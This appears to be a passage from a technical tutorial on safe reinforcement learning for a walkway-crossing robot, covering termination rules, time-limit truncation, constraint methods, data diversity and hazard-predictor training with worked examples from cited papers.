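On a real walkway, resets also take time. If a person needs two minutes to put the robot back, resetting takes 68 hours for 2,036 episodes and 20 hours for 606.

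### Two effects of an ending

Ending an episode can send the robot back to a start state, and it can stop later reward from counting in the value targets. These effects are separate, and common termination rules combine them differently.

| Rule | Robot goes back to the start | Later reward counts |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | Yes | No |
| Truncation | Yes | Yes, as an estimate |
| Soft termination | No | In part |
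| Carrying on after a violation | No | Yes |

The first column determines what data the robot collects next, and the second determines what the value network learns from the data.

### Stopping at the first violation

Suppose the planner lets each episode run for 200 steps even if the robot falls, and the robot can't get back up. The free explorer stays on the walkway for an average of 49 steps per episode, so about 75% of its buffer shows a robot lying underneath. No action makes any difference there, but most of the value network's training is on those states. This resembles class imbalance, where a classifier trained mostly on one kind of example has few of the others to learn from. For the filtered robot, the share is only about 18%, so the problem is worst early in training, when the policy is poor.

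*DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to copy recorded movements such as backflips, tested training without early termination, so that each episode ran for the full 20 seconds. Early termination proved crucial for many of the skills, partly because it kept characters from learning to fall over and mime the movement on the ground. Most of the figures come from a single training run, although the behaviour was reportedly consistent across several. Early termination is still used in *DeVI* (2026), which trains simulated hands to handle objects by imitating generated video. To save samples, it ends an episode when the body or the object strays too far from the reference.

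Early termination limits each episode to one fall, but it also fits more episodes into the same number of steps. The free explorer falls 2,000 times in 100,000 steps if each fall ends the episode, and 491 times if it stays down until step 200. Early termination works well in a simulator, because the extra falls do no harm and the robot spends its time on the walkway. A team with a limited risk budget should count falls over the whole run instead of per episode.

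The rule also prevents the robot from learning to recover. If episodes ended whenever the robot tilted more than 20 degrees, the buffer would contain no record of whether it then falls or regains its balance. A gust of wind after training could then put it in a state it has never had to handle. *Physics-based Motion Retargeting from Sparse Inputs* (2023), which makes simulated characters follow a person's movements, applies the rule more narrowly. It ends the episode once the character's upper body touches the ground, which it treats as an unrecoverable fall. The equivalent for the walkway is to end the episode when the robot falls but not when it stumbles.

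### The early-terminated decision process

Early termination began as a way of saving samples, but it can also enforce a safety limit. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one. They keep a running total b of the cost so far in the episode and change the reward as follows:

r′ = r(s, a) while b ≤ C, and r′ = rₑ when b first exceeds C

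Here C is the permitted total cost and rₑ is a termination reward. After breaching the cost limit, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where it earns no further reward. Any standard algorithm can then search for the best policy, because the limit is part of the environment.

Sun and colleagues prove that if rₑ is low enough, the best policy in the new problem is also the best policy that respects the limit in the original one. A policy that never breaches the limit earns the same reward in both problems, while one that breaches it earns only the reward it collected beforehand plus rₑ in the new problem. For example, if the best safe crossing earns 10 and an unsafe run collects 15 before it falls, any rₑ below −5 makes the safe crossing better.

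The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, so that each policy either always breaches the limit or never does. The equivalence needn't hold on a walkway where luck plays a part. Suppose the limit is a 5% chance of falling, and the robot has three gaits:

| Gait | Reward before any penalty | Chance of falling |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 8 | 1% |
| Brisk | 10 | 4% |
| Running | 12 | 20% |

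The brisk gait is the best one within the limit. With rₑ = −5, running scores highest, at 12 − 0.2 × 5 = 11 against 9.8 for the brisk gait. With rₑ = −100, the slow gait scores highest, at 7 against 6 for the brisk gait. The brisk gait scores highest only if rₑ is between about −67 and −12.5. When outcomes are random, the termination reward acts as a penalty for falling, and the planner has to tune it.

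Sun and colleagues also show that termination can reduce the worst-case regret, because the agent doesn't have to learn what to do in unsafe states. If Sᶜ of the S states are unsafe and the agent can never leave them, the worst-case regret without termination is at least S/(S − Sᶜ + 1) times the worst-case regret with it. With 100 states, of which 40 are unsafe, this lower bound is about 1.6.

Episodes that always end near the start give the agent a narrow range of data. Sun and colleagues therefore added a recurrent network that summarises the last few steps, to help the policy generalise to states it hasn't seen. They tested the combination in a maze with lava and reported how many of ten attempts succeeded.

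| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, a standard algorithm without constraints | 2 | 2 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 4 | 0 |
| PPO with an adjustable penalty on cost | 3 | 1 |
| Early termination with a recurrent network | 10 | 8 |

These results don't show how much of the gain came from early termination and how much from the recurrent network. Their locomotion experiments separate the two better. Simulated walkers learned to move only with early termination, whether or not they used the recurrent network.

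The method is least suitable when the limit allows some cost. Sun and colleagues found that they could usually treat the limit as zero and end the episode at the first breach, even in a task that allowed 25 breaches. But they describe a case where this fails, in which an agent starts inside a ring of costly ground, with the goal outside and permission to cross the ring once. If every crossing ends the episode, the agent never collects data from outside the ring.

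### Ending the reward without moving the robot

A softer rule reduces the later reward after a violation, by an amount that depends on how bad the violation was, and lets the robot carry on. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, give each step a termination probability δ and maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ (1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)…(1 − δₜ) rₜ ]

δ = the largest value of pᵢ × min(cᵢ/mᵢ, 1) over all constraints i

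Here cᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or 0 if it is within the limit. The scale mᵢ is a moving average of the largest recent excess, and pᵢ is the highest termination probability that constraint i can cause. The algorithm never actually draws a random ending. It multiplies the reward and all later value by 1 − δ, so the value target becomes

(1 − δ)(r + γ × estimate for the next state)

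Suppose the walkway robot's tilt limit is 20 degrees, the largest recent excess is 12 degrees, and p = 0.25. At a tilt of 26 degrees, δ = 0.25 × 6/12 = 0.125. If r = 1, γ = 0.99 and the next estimate is 50, the target is 0.875 × 50.5 = 44.2. At 32 degrees, δ is 0.25 and the target is 37.9. The robot therefore gains by reducing its tilt towards 20 degrees, even while it is still over the limit. If every violation ended the reward, both targets would be 0 and the robot would have no reason to prefer 26 degrees to 32.

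Chane-Sane and colleagues set p = 1 for collisions of the knees or body and for foot impacts that are too hard. For other limits, such as joint torque, p rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot could explore first and had to be stricter later. They trained a four-legged robot in simulation with more than 60 constraint terms. These are the results for walking on flat ground, averaged over four training runs:

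| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every violation ends the reward | 0 | – |
| A penalty-based method, N-P3O | 593 | 8% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 683 | 0.5% |

Strict termination probably failed because an untrained robot always violates at least one of the 60 constraints, so it never receives any reward to learn from. This test was harder than Sun and colleagues' lava mazes, and the strict version was a modification of Constraints as Terminations that lacked the recurrent network Sun and colleagues used. The result shows that strict termination is a poor choice when the robot starts out violating constraints, but it is weaker evidence about a robot that starts out standing safely on a walkway.

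On a real robot, the trained policy succeeded in 79% of attempts over stairs, a slope and a platform, and spent 0.5% of the time over the torque limit. When Chane-Sane and colleagues expressed the task itself as a constraint, success rose to 91% and the time over the limit rose to 1.7%.

The scale mᵢ can cause problems when the stages of a task have different requirements. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) train a simulated spacecraft to approach a piece of debris, grip it and stop it spinning. The spacecraft should move at no more than 0.01 m/s while gripping, but it approaches at about 0.1 m/s. If the limit applied throughout, the approach would exceed it by 0.09 m/s in every batch, and this excess would set the scale. Exceeding the limit by 0.01 m/s during gripping would then give only δ = 0.25 × 0.01/0.09 ≈ 0.03, so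 the limit would have little effect when it is needed.

They split the limit into a loose one that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale. The same excess then gives δ ≈ 0.5. Half of this increase comes from doubling p from 0.25 to 0.5 rather than from the split. The final policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials. A walkway robot that may move fast on the open deck but must place its feet slowly at a gap would need the same kind of split.

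### Shortening the horizon

Constraints as Terminations works well, but it isn't obvious which constrained problem it solves. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, answer this question for a closely related method. They give each step a continuation probability α, and use it to shrink both the reward and the discount factor:

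α = exp(−λ × total excess over the limits at this step)

reward becomes αr, and discount factor becomes γα

The value target is therefore α(r + γ × next estimate), which has the same form as before, with α in place of 1 − δ. With λ = 0.2, an excess of 1 unit removes 18% of the current and later reward, and an excess of 5 units removes 63%. The simulator keeps running in both cases.

A discount factor γ is equivalent to a random deadline that arrives with probability 1 − γ at each step. Milosevic and colleagues prove that their method corresponds to maximising reward subject to a minimum probability of surviving until that deadline, meaning that none of the imaginary endings happens first. To enforce the survival requirement more strongly, the planner adds a constant η to the reward at every step. Because η counts only while the agent survives, it directly rewards survival.

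The replay buffer stores the original rewards and violations, and the algorithm computes α when it draws a batch, so a planner can make λ stricter during training and still use the old data. One of the paper's two algorithms treats an imaginary ending as the end of all later decisions. The other stops the reward but keeps regulating how far the policy may move in each update.

Milosevic and colleagues tested the second algorithm on simulated human bodies with limits on speed, ground forces, joint torques and muscle use. On the most complex body, which has 90 muscles, the algorithm produced walking that matched human measurements for 62.9% of the gait cycle, compared with 64.6% for an existing specialised method. It reached its best result after 21 million training steps, while the existing method took 90 million. Each method had only three runs, so the difference in training speed is more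 convincing than the small difference in gait.

The method doesn't control average total cost in general. If λ = 1, a policy whose total excess is always 0.69 has a survival probability of 50%. So does a policy whose total excess is 0 in half its runs and 1,000 in the other half, which averages 500. In the CarButton benchmark task, one of the algorithms with a fixed λ either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward. Milosevic and colleagues state that the method doesn't forbid any action, so it can't replace a shield.

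### When a time limit looks like a fall

*Gymnasium* (2024), a widely used interface for reinforcement learning environments, reports termination and truncation separately because the value target should still include the estimated value of the final state after a truncation.

Suppose the robot is walking steadily when it reaches the time limit at step 200. It earns 1 for that step, the next state has an estimated value of 60, and γ = 0.99. The correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4. If the code treats the time limit as a termination, the target is 1, the same as if the robot had fallen on that step without a penalty. The network then learns to assign very low values to the places the robot reaches at step 200, even though they may be close to the far end.

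The error also spreads to earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that paces up and down the walkway, never falls and earns 1 per step has a true value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If one transition in 200 is wrongly counted as an ending and the state doesn't include the time, the estimate V settles at about 67, the solution of V = 1 + 0.99 × (199/200) × V.

The same mistake makes a safety critic underestimate danger. Suppose time runs out while the robot is leaning over the edge, and the critic scores the next state's risk at 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the target should be 0.72. Treating the time limit as a safe ending makes the target 0, so the critic learns that leaning over the edge is harmless. Failures are already scarce in the data, and this error also removes some of the evidence that a state is dangerous.

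Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on value estimates and rewards. With correct targets, a simulated one-legged hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, found that correct targets also brought significant improvements with a different algorithm, particularly for two simulated robots that often reach the time limit.

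A replay buffer makes the error worse, because the places where time runs out change as the policy improves, so old records contain endings that no longer apply. In a grid world with a 200-step limit, Pardo and colleagues found that performance dropped quickly as the buffer got larger, but buffer size made almost no difference when the targets were correct.

Sometimes the deadline is real, as when a robot's battery lasts exactly 200 steps. Reward after the deadline then shouldn't count, but the state should include the time left, because the same position has a different value at step 10 than at step 190. A real deadline can encourage dangerous behaviour as it approaches. Pardo and colleagues' hopper, trained with a real limit of 300 steps, learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain distance, because falling could no longer reduce its reward. A walkway robot trained this way needs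 a fall penalty that still applies on the last step.

### When falling pays

If most rewards are negative, an agent can sometimes maximize its total reward by ending the episode early. Suppose the walkway robot loses 1 point per step, to encourage speed, and gains 100 for reaching the far end after 150 steps. It scores −50 for crossing but only −1 for falling on the first step. A larger reward for crossing doesn't fully solve the problem, because an untrained robot has never reached the far end. It has only lost points by staying on the walkway, so it may learn to jump off before it ever receives that reward.

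The planner can prevent this with a large enough fall penalty. If every step earns at least r_min, any continuation is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). With r_min = −1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is −100, so a termination reward below −100 makes falling worse than anything else the robot could do. A smaller penalty may be enough in a short task. In Sun and colleagues' maze, an agent lost 0.1 per step for at most 32 steps, or 3.2 in total, and the termination reward was −10. They found that larger penalties made agents more cautious and lowered their task reward, so a planner shouldn't just make the penalty as large as possible.

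The other option is to add a bonus for every step on which the robot is still upright. This affects which policy is best because a robot that falls ends the episode and stops collecting the bonus. If episodes never terminated, adding the same constant to every reward would not change the best policy. Reda and colleagues tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker, with ten training runs for each. A bonus of 1 worked much better than the other two. With no bonus, the walker tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced on the spot and never took a step.

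Constraints as Terminations and stochastic decision horizons both multiply later reward by a number below 1 when the agent breaks a limit. If that reward is negative, multiplying makes it less negative, so the agent gains by breaking the limit. Both methods therefore assume that rewards are zero or positive, and a planner who uses them has to shift negative rewards upwards first.

### Choosing the cap and the rule

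For the walkway robot, a planner could go through these steps before the main run:

1. End the episode at a fall, because the robot can't continue. Let it carry on through danger states, so that the buffer contains both recoveries and falls. For limits that the robot can exceed and then return to, such as tilt, use soft termination.
2. Measure how long a competent crossing takes, and set the cap comfortably above the slowest acceptable one. If that is 150 steps, a cap of 200 leaves some room. Check it again with any filter switched on, since Carr and colleagues' shield made a rover too slow to finish short episodes.
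3. Do a short pilot run and estimate p. For example, 40 falls in 2,000 steps gives 2%. The formula then predicts 98 episodes that survive 150 steps in the main run. If this is too few, a longer cap won't help, and the planner has to lower the risk or start some episodes further along.
4. Shorten the cap if the robot spends many steps standing around after it has crossed. If some episodes start further along, a shorter cap can also spread the data more evenly. *Physics-based Motion Retargeting from Sparse Inputs* resets its characters every 500 steps for this reason, but each reset puts them at a random point in the movement. If every reset leads back to the near end, a shorter cap only adds more data from there.
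5. Store termination and truncation as separate fields, along with the last state before the reset. Check by hand that one truncated transition gives the right target, for both the value network and the safety critic.
6. Compare the fall penalty with r_min/(1 − γ). During the pilot, look for episodes that get shorter while total reward rises, which suggests that the robot is learning to fall.
7. Try two caps with the same total number of steps, and test both policies in episodes much longer than either cap. A policy that dives at the deadline will look good at step 200 and be on the ground by step 210.

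## Keeping the collected samples varied

After 100,000 steps, the walkway robot has 100,000 records. Because it hardly moves between steps, most records are close copies of the one before, so the buffer contains much less information than its size suggests.

### What a correlated sample is worth

The *effective sample size* of a series is the number of independent samples that would give an equally accurate estimate. According to Stan's *effective sample size*, a reference page for the statistics software Stan, the error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of this number, and not with the square root of the number of records. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), which deals with fluid simulations, gives the general formula:

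effective sample size = n / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖ)

Here ρₖ is the correlation between values k steps apart, and k runs from 1 to n − 1. Suppose neighbouring steps have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, so that ρₖ = ρᵏ. In a long series, the sum is then close to ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …, which equals ρ/(1 − ρ), and the formula becomes

effective sample size = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

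With ρ = 0.9, the sum is 9 and the denominator is 19, so 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 526 independent ones. With ρ = 0.99, they are equivalent to about 50. Zięba (2010), in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, warns that the standard formula for the variance of a mean does not work for autocorrelated data. If a planner applies it to 10,000 tilt readings at ρ = 0.9, the error bar on the average tilt is about 4.4 times too narrow.

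The short formula applies to the average of one quantity over a long stationary series. The effective sample size is different for other estimates. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) estimates the correlation between two series, for which 480 monthly observations at ρ = 0.9 are equivalent to about 50 independent ones. For the average of either series, the short formula gives 25.

The statistics of a training run don't stay constant, because the policy keeps changing and the robot's position increases steadily during each crossing. A planner can still apply the formula to a quantity such as tilt, over a period of training when the policy is fixed, and treat the result as a rough guide.

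It is less clear how much correlation slows the training of a network. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a common method from learning theory, which divides the data into nearly independent blocks and counts each block as one sample. This method relies on the mixing time, which *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017) explains as the time a random process needs before its state is as good as a fresh draw. But in *Learning with little mixing*, Ziemann and Tu (2022) prove that, under certain conditions, least-squares learning can match the rate for independent data after an initial period. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (2024) has a similar result, in which the main error term doesn't directly depend on the mixing time. Ziemann and Tu assume that each target is the true value plus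 unpredictable noise. A value network's targets contain its own estimates, so their result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

Drawing random batches from the buffer keeps near-copies out of the same batch but adds no information. Running robots in parallel collects data sooner but doesn't increase the information per step either. Effective sample sizes add up across separate series, according to R Documentation's *effectiveSize*, so ten robots that take 1,000 steps each collect about as much information as one robot that takes 10,000.

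### Why safe behaviour narrows coverage

Effective sample size also doesn't account for places the robot never goes. Suppose each edge of the walkway is 50 cm from the middle, and the robot's sideways position follows a normal distribution around the middle. With a standard deviation of 20 cm, the robot spends about 4.6% of its time within 10 cm of an edge or beyond it, which gives about 4,600 records in 100,000 steps. If it learns to walk straighter and the standard deviation falls to 10 cm, it collects only about six such records, a drop of more than 99% even though no filter has removed any data.

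*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* addresses this problem for the robot arm whose cautious safety policy may never grasp the bag. The arm's filter looks for a safe action close to the one the task policy proposes, so its critic has to score the task policy's actions accurately. The remedy is to fill half the buffer with runs of the safety policy and half with runs of the task policy. All these runs take place inside a learned model of what the cameras would show, so a simulated spill does no harm.

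In one test, the arm gripped a bag of sweets by its closed end and lifted it along a fixed diagonal path. Without a filter, the sweets always spilled. When the filter's critic had learned only from the safety policy's runs, the filter allowed erratic movements and the sweets spilled in 20% of trials. With the mixed buffer, the filter removed the dangerous part of the motion, and the arm slid the bag along the table. The published plots show ten attempts per method, so 20% may mean only two spills.

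A second test used the real task policy, with 20 trials from each of three starting arrangements. The success rate was 38% without a filter and 80% with the new one, which also prevented every spill. A simpler filter, which switches fully to the safety policy when danger rises, prevented every spill too, but the arm often stalled, so the success rate stayed at 38%. Nobody ran this test with an unmixed buffer, so the rise to 80% can't be credited to mixing. Much of the rise came from a training term that makes the danger score change gradually, since the new filter's success rate without that term was also 38%.

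The method assumes the task policy is fixed in advance. The walkway robot's task policy changes throughout training, so a planner would have to keep adding its latest runs to the critic's buffer.

### Starting episodes in different places

The most direct way to widen coverage is to start some episodes further along. Suppose a crossing takes 150 steps, the episode ends at the far end, and the robot has a 2% chance of falling at each step. This is where its records come from:

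| Part of the walkway | Every start at the near end | Starts at random positions |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 67% | 18% |
| Middle third | 24% | 37% |
| Last third | 9% | 44% |

The robot still falls about 2,000 times in 100,000 steps, but the falls now happen in more varied places. Episodes are shorter, so the same 100,000 steps take about 2,900 of them instead of 2,100. At two minutes per reset, the extra resets add 27 hours of work on a real walkway. A random start can also put the robot in a pose from which no policy could save it, which adds a fall without showing how to avoid one.

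Random starts also make the robot look safer than it is. With a filter and a 0.2% risk per step, it has a 26% chance of falling during a full crossing. Averaged over random starts, the chance is 14%, because many episodes begin near the end of the crossing. An algorithm that keeps this average below a limit may still leave the risk of a full crossing above it, so the planner should check the risk from the real starting point.

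If resets take too long, a team can try to learn with fewer. Under the 200-step cap, the filtered robot needs 606 resets, of which about 200 follow falls. If the robot turned round at the far end and kept walking, a person would have to reset it only after falls, which would cut the time spent on resets from 20 hours to less than 7. The buffer would also gain records of walking the other way. However, each run would begin where the last one ended, so a robot that started pacing up and down one stretch would stay there. The return policy in *Leave No Trace* avoids this but brings the robot back to the same starting states each time.

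### Samples close to the line

A planner can also choose starting states that lead towards known danger states. The argument for this is that samples close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, on both sides, are the most useful for locating it.

Suppose the robot falls whenever it puts a foot less than 10 cm from the edge, but nobody knows this distance. If it tries 100 random positions between 0 and 50 cm, it falls about 20 times and narrows the distance to a range about 1 cm wide. If it instead always tries the middle of the range still in doubt, it tries 25, 12.5, 6.3, 9.4, 10.9 and 10.2 cm. A step at 40 cm would add nothing after the safe step at 25 cm. After six trials and two falls, the robot knows that the distance is between 9.4 and 10.2 cm.

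Real falls are partly random, so each position needs several trials. The boundary also depends on speed, tilt and the rest of the state, so the robot has to find it in many places. If a start near the edge leads to a fall 30% of the time, a risk budget of 25 falls allows only about 83 such starts. The safe-set methods described earlier also favour samples near the boundary, but they approach it only from the safe side.

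In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) tested a version of this idea on two standard simulations, a four-legged robot called Ant and a cart that balances a pole. After a first phase of ordinary training, they used 1,000 runs to draw a cautious boundary and a generous boundary around the safe states, with the states between them in dispute. They identified which start states had led to disputed states and continued training from those starts only. The table shows the lower and upper bounds they then obtained on the chance of a violation.

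| Second phase of training | Ant | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11–0.41 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Starts that lead to disputed states | 0.09–0.18 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Ordinary training | 0.20–0.45 | 0.21–0.43 |
| More random actions | 0.22–0.48 | 0.19–0.52 |
| Curriculum Adversarial Training | 0.09–0.24 | 0.10–0.19 |

The targeted starts narrowed the bounds a lot, while more random actions did not. This supports the claim only indirectly, because the experiment measured how tightly the bounds enclose a policy's violation rate, not how accurately a critic sorts safe states from unsafe ones. The policy also improved during the second phase, which could have narrowed the bounds by itself. Curriculum Adversarial Training, which challenges the agent without drawing any boundaries, came close to the same result.

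The method also assumes that every start state is safe, and it can look only for boundaries between safe and unsafe states that its current estimates already suggest. A critic trained only on samples near a boundary learns nothing about hazards far from it, so some samples should still come from the rest of the state space.

### Keeping parallel robots out of step

In a simulator, thousands of copies of the robot can train at once. PPO, a popular algorithm, learns from each new batch of data and then discards it. If every copy starts together and each batch covers ten steps, the first batch contains only steps 1 to 10 of the crossing, the next only steps 11 to 20, and so on. With a 200-step cap, the network trains on a given stage of the task only once every 20 updates and may forget it in between.

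Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by running some copies forward before training begins. On the walkway, there would be 20 groups, each ten steps ahead of the next, so every batch would contain all stages. They tested the method on a simulated arm that stacks one cube on another in episodes of 100 steps. These are the steps it needed to reach a 75% success rate, averaged over three training runs:

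| Steps per copy in each batch | Resets together | Staggered resets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35.8 million | 16.2 million |
| 16 | 18.5 million | 17.2 million |
| 32 | 24.1 million | 23.2 million |
| 64 | 50.5 million | 50.1 million |
| 100 | 49.6 million | 49.6 million |

Staggering halved the data needed with the shortest of these batches and made almost no difference for batches of 32 steps or more. At 100 steps, each batch already covers a whole episode. Training with batches of 1, 2 or 4 steps never reached the target with either method.

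Staggering also made no clear difference for a simulated humanoid learning to walk. Bharthulwar and colleagues explain that falls come at unpredictable times, which already puts the copies out of step. On the walkway, 98% of the free explorers would fall at least once before the first 200-step limit, compared with only 33% of the robots with a filter, so a safer robot has more to gain from staggering. Early resets aren't always enough, though, since staggering still helped a simulated hand that often dropped its object.

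Bharthulwar and colleagues randomized the starting level in a toy task with ten levels, but saw only marginal gains when they used ordinary resets. Nearly all of the starts were in the first three levels, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from starts spread over the whole task.

Staggering changes when each copy resets but not how it behaves, so it adds little risk outside the warm-up, when the copies act randomly or follow an untrained policy. It spreads data over time, but not necessarily over places. At a 2% risk per step, only about one copy in 50 would survive a warm-up of 190 steps, so few would get far along the walkway. Staggering also requires several copies, so a team with one real robot can't use it.

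### Running several safe policies

A single careful policy collects data on only one way of crossing the environment. In *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) instead run a set of different policies that have all passed a safety test.

The test estimates a new policy's reward from old data by giving each recorded episode a weight. The weight is the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy takes a short step 50% of the time, and an episode consists of ten short steps. For a new policy that takes short steps 55% of the time, the episode's weight is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6. For one that takes them 90% of the time, it is 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357, so one episode can dominate the estimate. Because estimates for such different policies are so uncertain, the test tends to reject these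 policies, even if they would be better. It therefore tends to accept policies similar to the old one, which then collect similar data.

Running several policies makes the test fairer. The ideal split of episodes among them depends on which candidates come next, which nobody knows in advance. Cohen, Yu and Wright prove that an equal split has the smallest worst-case distance from the ideal, where distance is the sum of the differences in each policy's number of episodes. With 100 episodes and four policies, the worst-case distance is 150 for an equal split and 200 for running only one policy. In experiments on three domains, their method improved quickly while performing safely.

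The method depends on the task having several good solutions. If a walkway is so narrow that only one gait works, the policies will all be alike. The policies also become less varied as they approach the optimum.

"Safe" here means that a policy's expected reward is above a minimum, so a team that cares about falls would have to apply the same test to cost. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe policy, and the errors are independent, a set of ten policies has a 40% chance of including at least one unsafe policy. But each policy runs in only a tenth of the episodes, so the expected share of episodes that use an unsafe policy is still at most 5%.

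### Rewarding novelty

A novelty bonus is extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) tests how data collected this way affect later learning. In its framework, ExORL, an agent first explores for a million steps without any task reward. Some agents seek states where a learned model predicts badly, and others try to cover as many states as possible or to learn distinct skills. The researchers then add a task's rewards to the stored records and train a new policy on those records alone.

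One experiment with a simulated two-legged walker compared data from exploration with data from an agent learning to stand. Policies trained on the exploration data performed 106% better on average over four tasks: standing, walking, running and flipping. The standing data were good for learning to stand but poor for the other tasks. A mixture with 25% exploration data did nearly as well on new tasks as exploration data alone.

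The benefit depended on the learning algorithm. TD3, which has no special protection against gaps in the data, did best on exploration data. A version of TD3 that stays close to the recorded behaviour gained much less from the mixture, since much of that behaviour was unrelated to the task.

Seeking novelty can also lead the agent away from useful states. With a simulated arm called Jaco, data from purely random actions worked better than data from every exploration method. Yarats and colleagues found that the exploration methods had explored too widely and taken the arm outside its workspace, while random actions kept the hand near its starting position.

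They didn't measure violations. Such a bonus can be dangerous on a real walkway because a careful robot rarely visits the edge, so the edge stays novel. If the bonus is c/√n after n visits, a spot in the middle with 10,000 visits earns 0.01c, and a spot at the edge with four visits earns 0.5c. The bonus at the edge falls to 0.1c only after 100 visits, which would mean about ten falls if each visit has a 10% chance of one. The planner should therefore keep the filter or cost limit on while the bonus applies. Huang and colleagues' algorithm similarly runs the most uncertain policy that is still within its limit.

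### What variety cannot repair

All these methods spread samples only over situations the training setup can produce. If the walkway is indoors, no start state includes wind, so a robot that has visited every plank in every pose still has no data on gusts. Prashant and Easwaran generate new states with a network, but that network learns from states the agent has already visited. They also assume that runs during training are representative of runs after it.

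Rare hazards, such as gusts of wind, can also be missing from the samples by chance. Starting episodes in more places wouldn't help if the gusts don't depend on where the robot starts. An engineer who knows about gusts can add them to the simulator or push the robot at random moments during training.

More varied data also can't help the robot distinguish states that look identical to its sensors. Suppose one plank in 20 is rotten, and the sensors can't detect it. A safety critic that doesn't receive the robot's position as input can at best learn the average risk across all the planks, however many the robot tries. To distinguish the rotten plank, the critic would need data from another sensor or a record of which plank the robot is standing on.

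## Mixing safe and unsafe states when training a hazard predictor

A robot's hazard predictor needs enough examples of both danger states and safe ones, even when the robot's sensors can tell them apart. Danger states become rarer in the data as the robot improves. If each fall adds five danger states to the buffer, their share of the data is five times the chance of falling at each step.

| Chance of falling per step | Danger states in the data | Average number in a batch of 256 | Batches with none |
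|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 25.6 | Almost none |
| 0.2% | 1% | 2.6 | 8% |
| 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.26 | 77% |

The last column assumes that the algorithm draws its batches uniformly. If 0.1% of the states are unsafe, the chance that a batch of 256 contains none of them is 0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.77. Most updates then use only safe states, and a network that rates every state as safe is right 99.9% of the time, which is the class imbalance problem again.

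The size of the buffer also affects the mix of safe and danger states. Suppose the robot's chance of falling at each step is 2% for the first 20,000 steps, 0.2% for the next 30,000 and 0.02% for the last 50,000. A buffer that keeps everything holds 2,350 danger states, or about 2.4%. A buffer that keeps only the latest 20,000 steps holds 20 danger states, from four falls.

### How an agent forgets a catastrophe

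*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first released in 2016) examined what happens after a deep Q-network (DQN) learns to avoid a catastrophe. A DQN scores every action on a short list so that the agent can take the best one. Once the policy avoids the catastrophe, the agent stops collecting data about it. The network's weights keep changing to fit newer data, and nothing prevents the policy from drifting back towards the old mistake. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

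Keeping every record only slows the forgetting, because the share of catastrophes in the batches still shrinks towards zero. A large penalty for falling doesn't prevent it either, since the buffer discards the penalty along with the record of the fall. An agent that stores its values in a table doesn't have this problem, because changing one entry doesn't change the others.

Lipton and colleagues designed a toy problem, *Adventure Seeker*, to show the effect. A player stands on a hill between positions 0 and 1. Each move takes the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of a similar size. The reward equals the player's position, so it increases to the right, but the player falls if it goes past either end. A good policy only has to move right below some position and left above it. The DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but after more training it always moved right. When balancing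 a pole on a cart, it eventually failed at a constant rate.

### Separate buffers for danger and safety

Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, trains a second network, called the fear model, to estimate the chance that a state will lead to a catastrophe within k steps, where k is the *fear radius*.

1. After a catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last k states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode in a safe buffer. If the episode lasted fewer than k steps, all of its states go in the danger buffer.
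2. After every step, the algorithm draws half a batch from each buffer and trains the fear model to output 1 for the danger states and 0 for the safe ones.
3. It trains the DQN on ordinary batches from the main replay buffer, but subtracts a penalty from each target:

target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here F is the fear model's output, λ is a number called the *fear factor*, and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. The formula leaves out the discount factor. Suppose r = 1, the best next action is worth 60 and λ = 40. The target is then 59 if F = 0.05 and 25 if F = 0.9. Lipton and colleagues raised λ gradually from zero because this made training more stable.

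Catastrophes are rare enough that the danger buffer can keep all of them, so even the first fall stays in the training data until the end of the run. This has a drawback they don't discuss. An early policy may fall from a pose that a later policy could easily recover from, but the danger buffer still labels that pose as dangerous.

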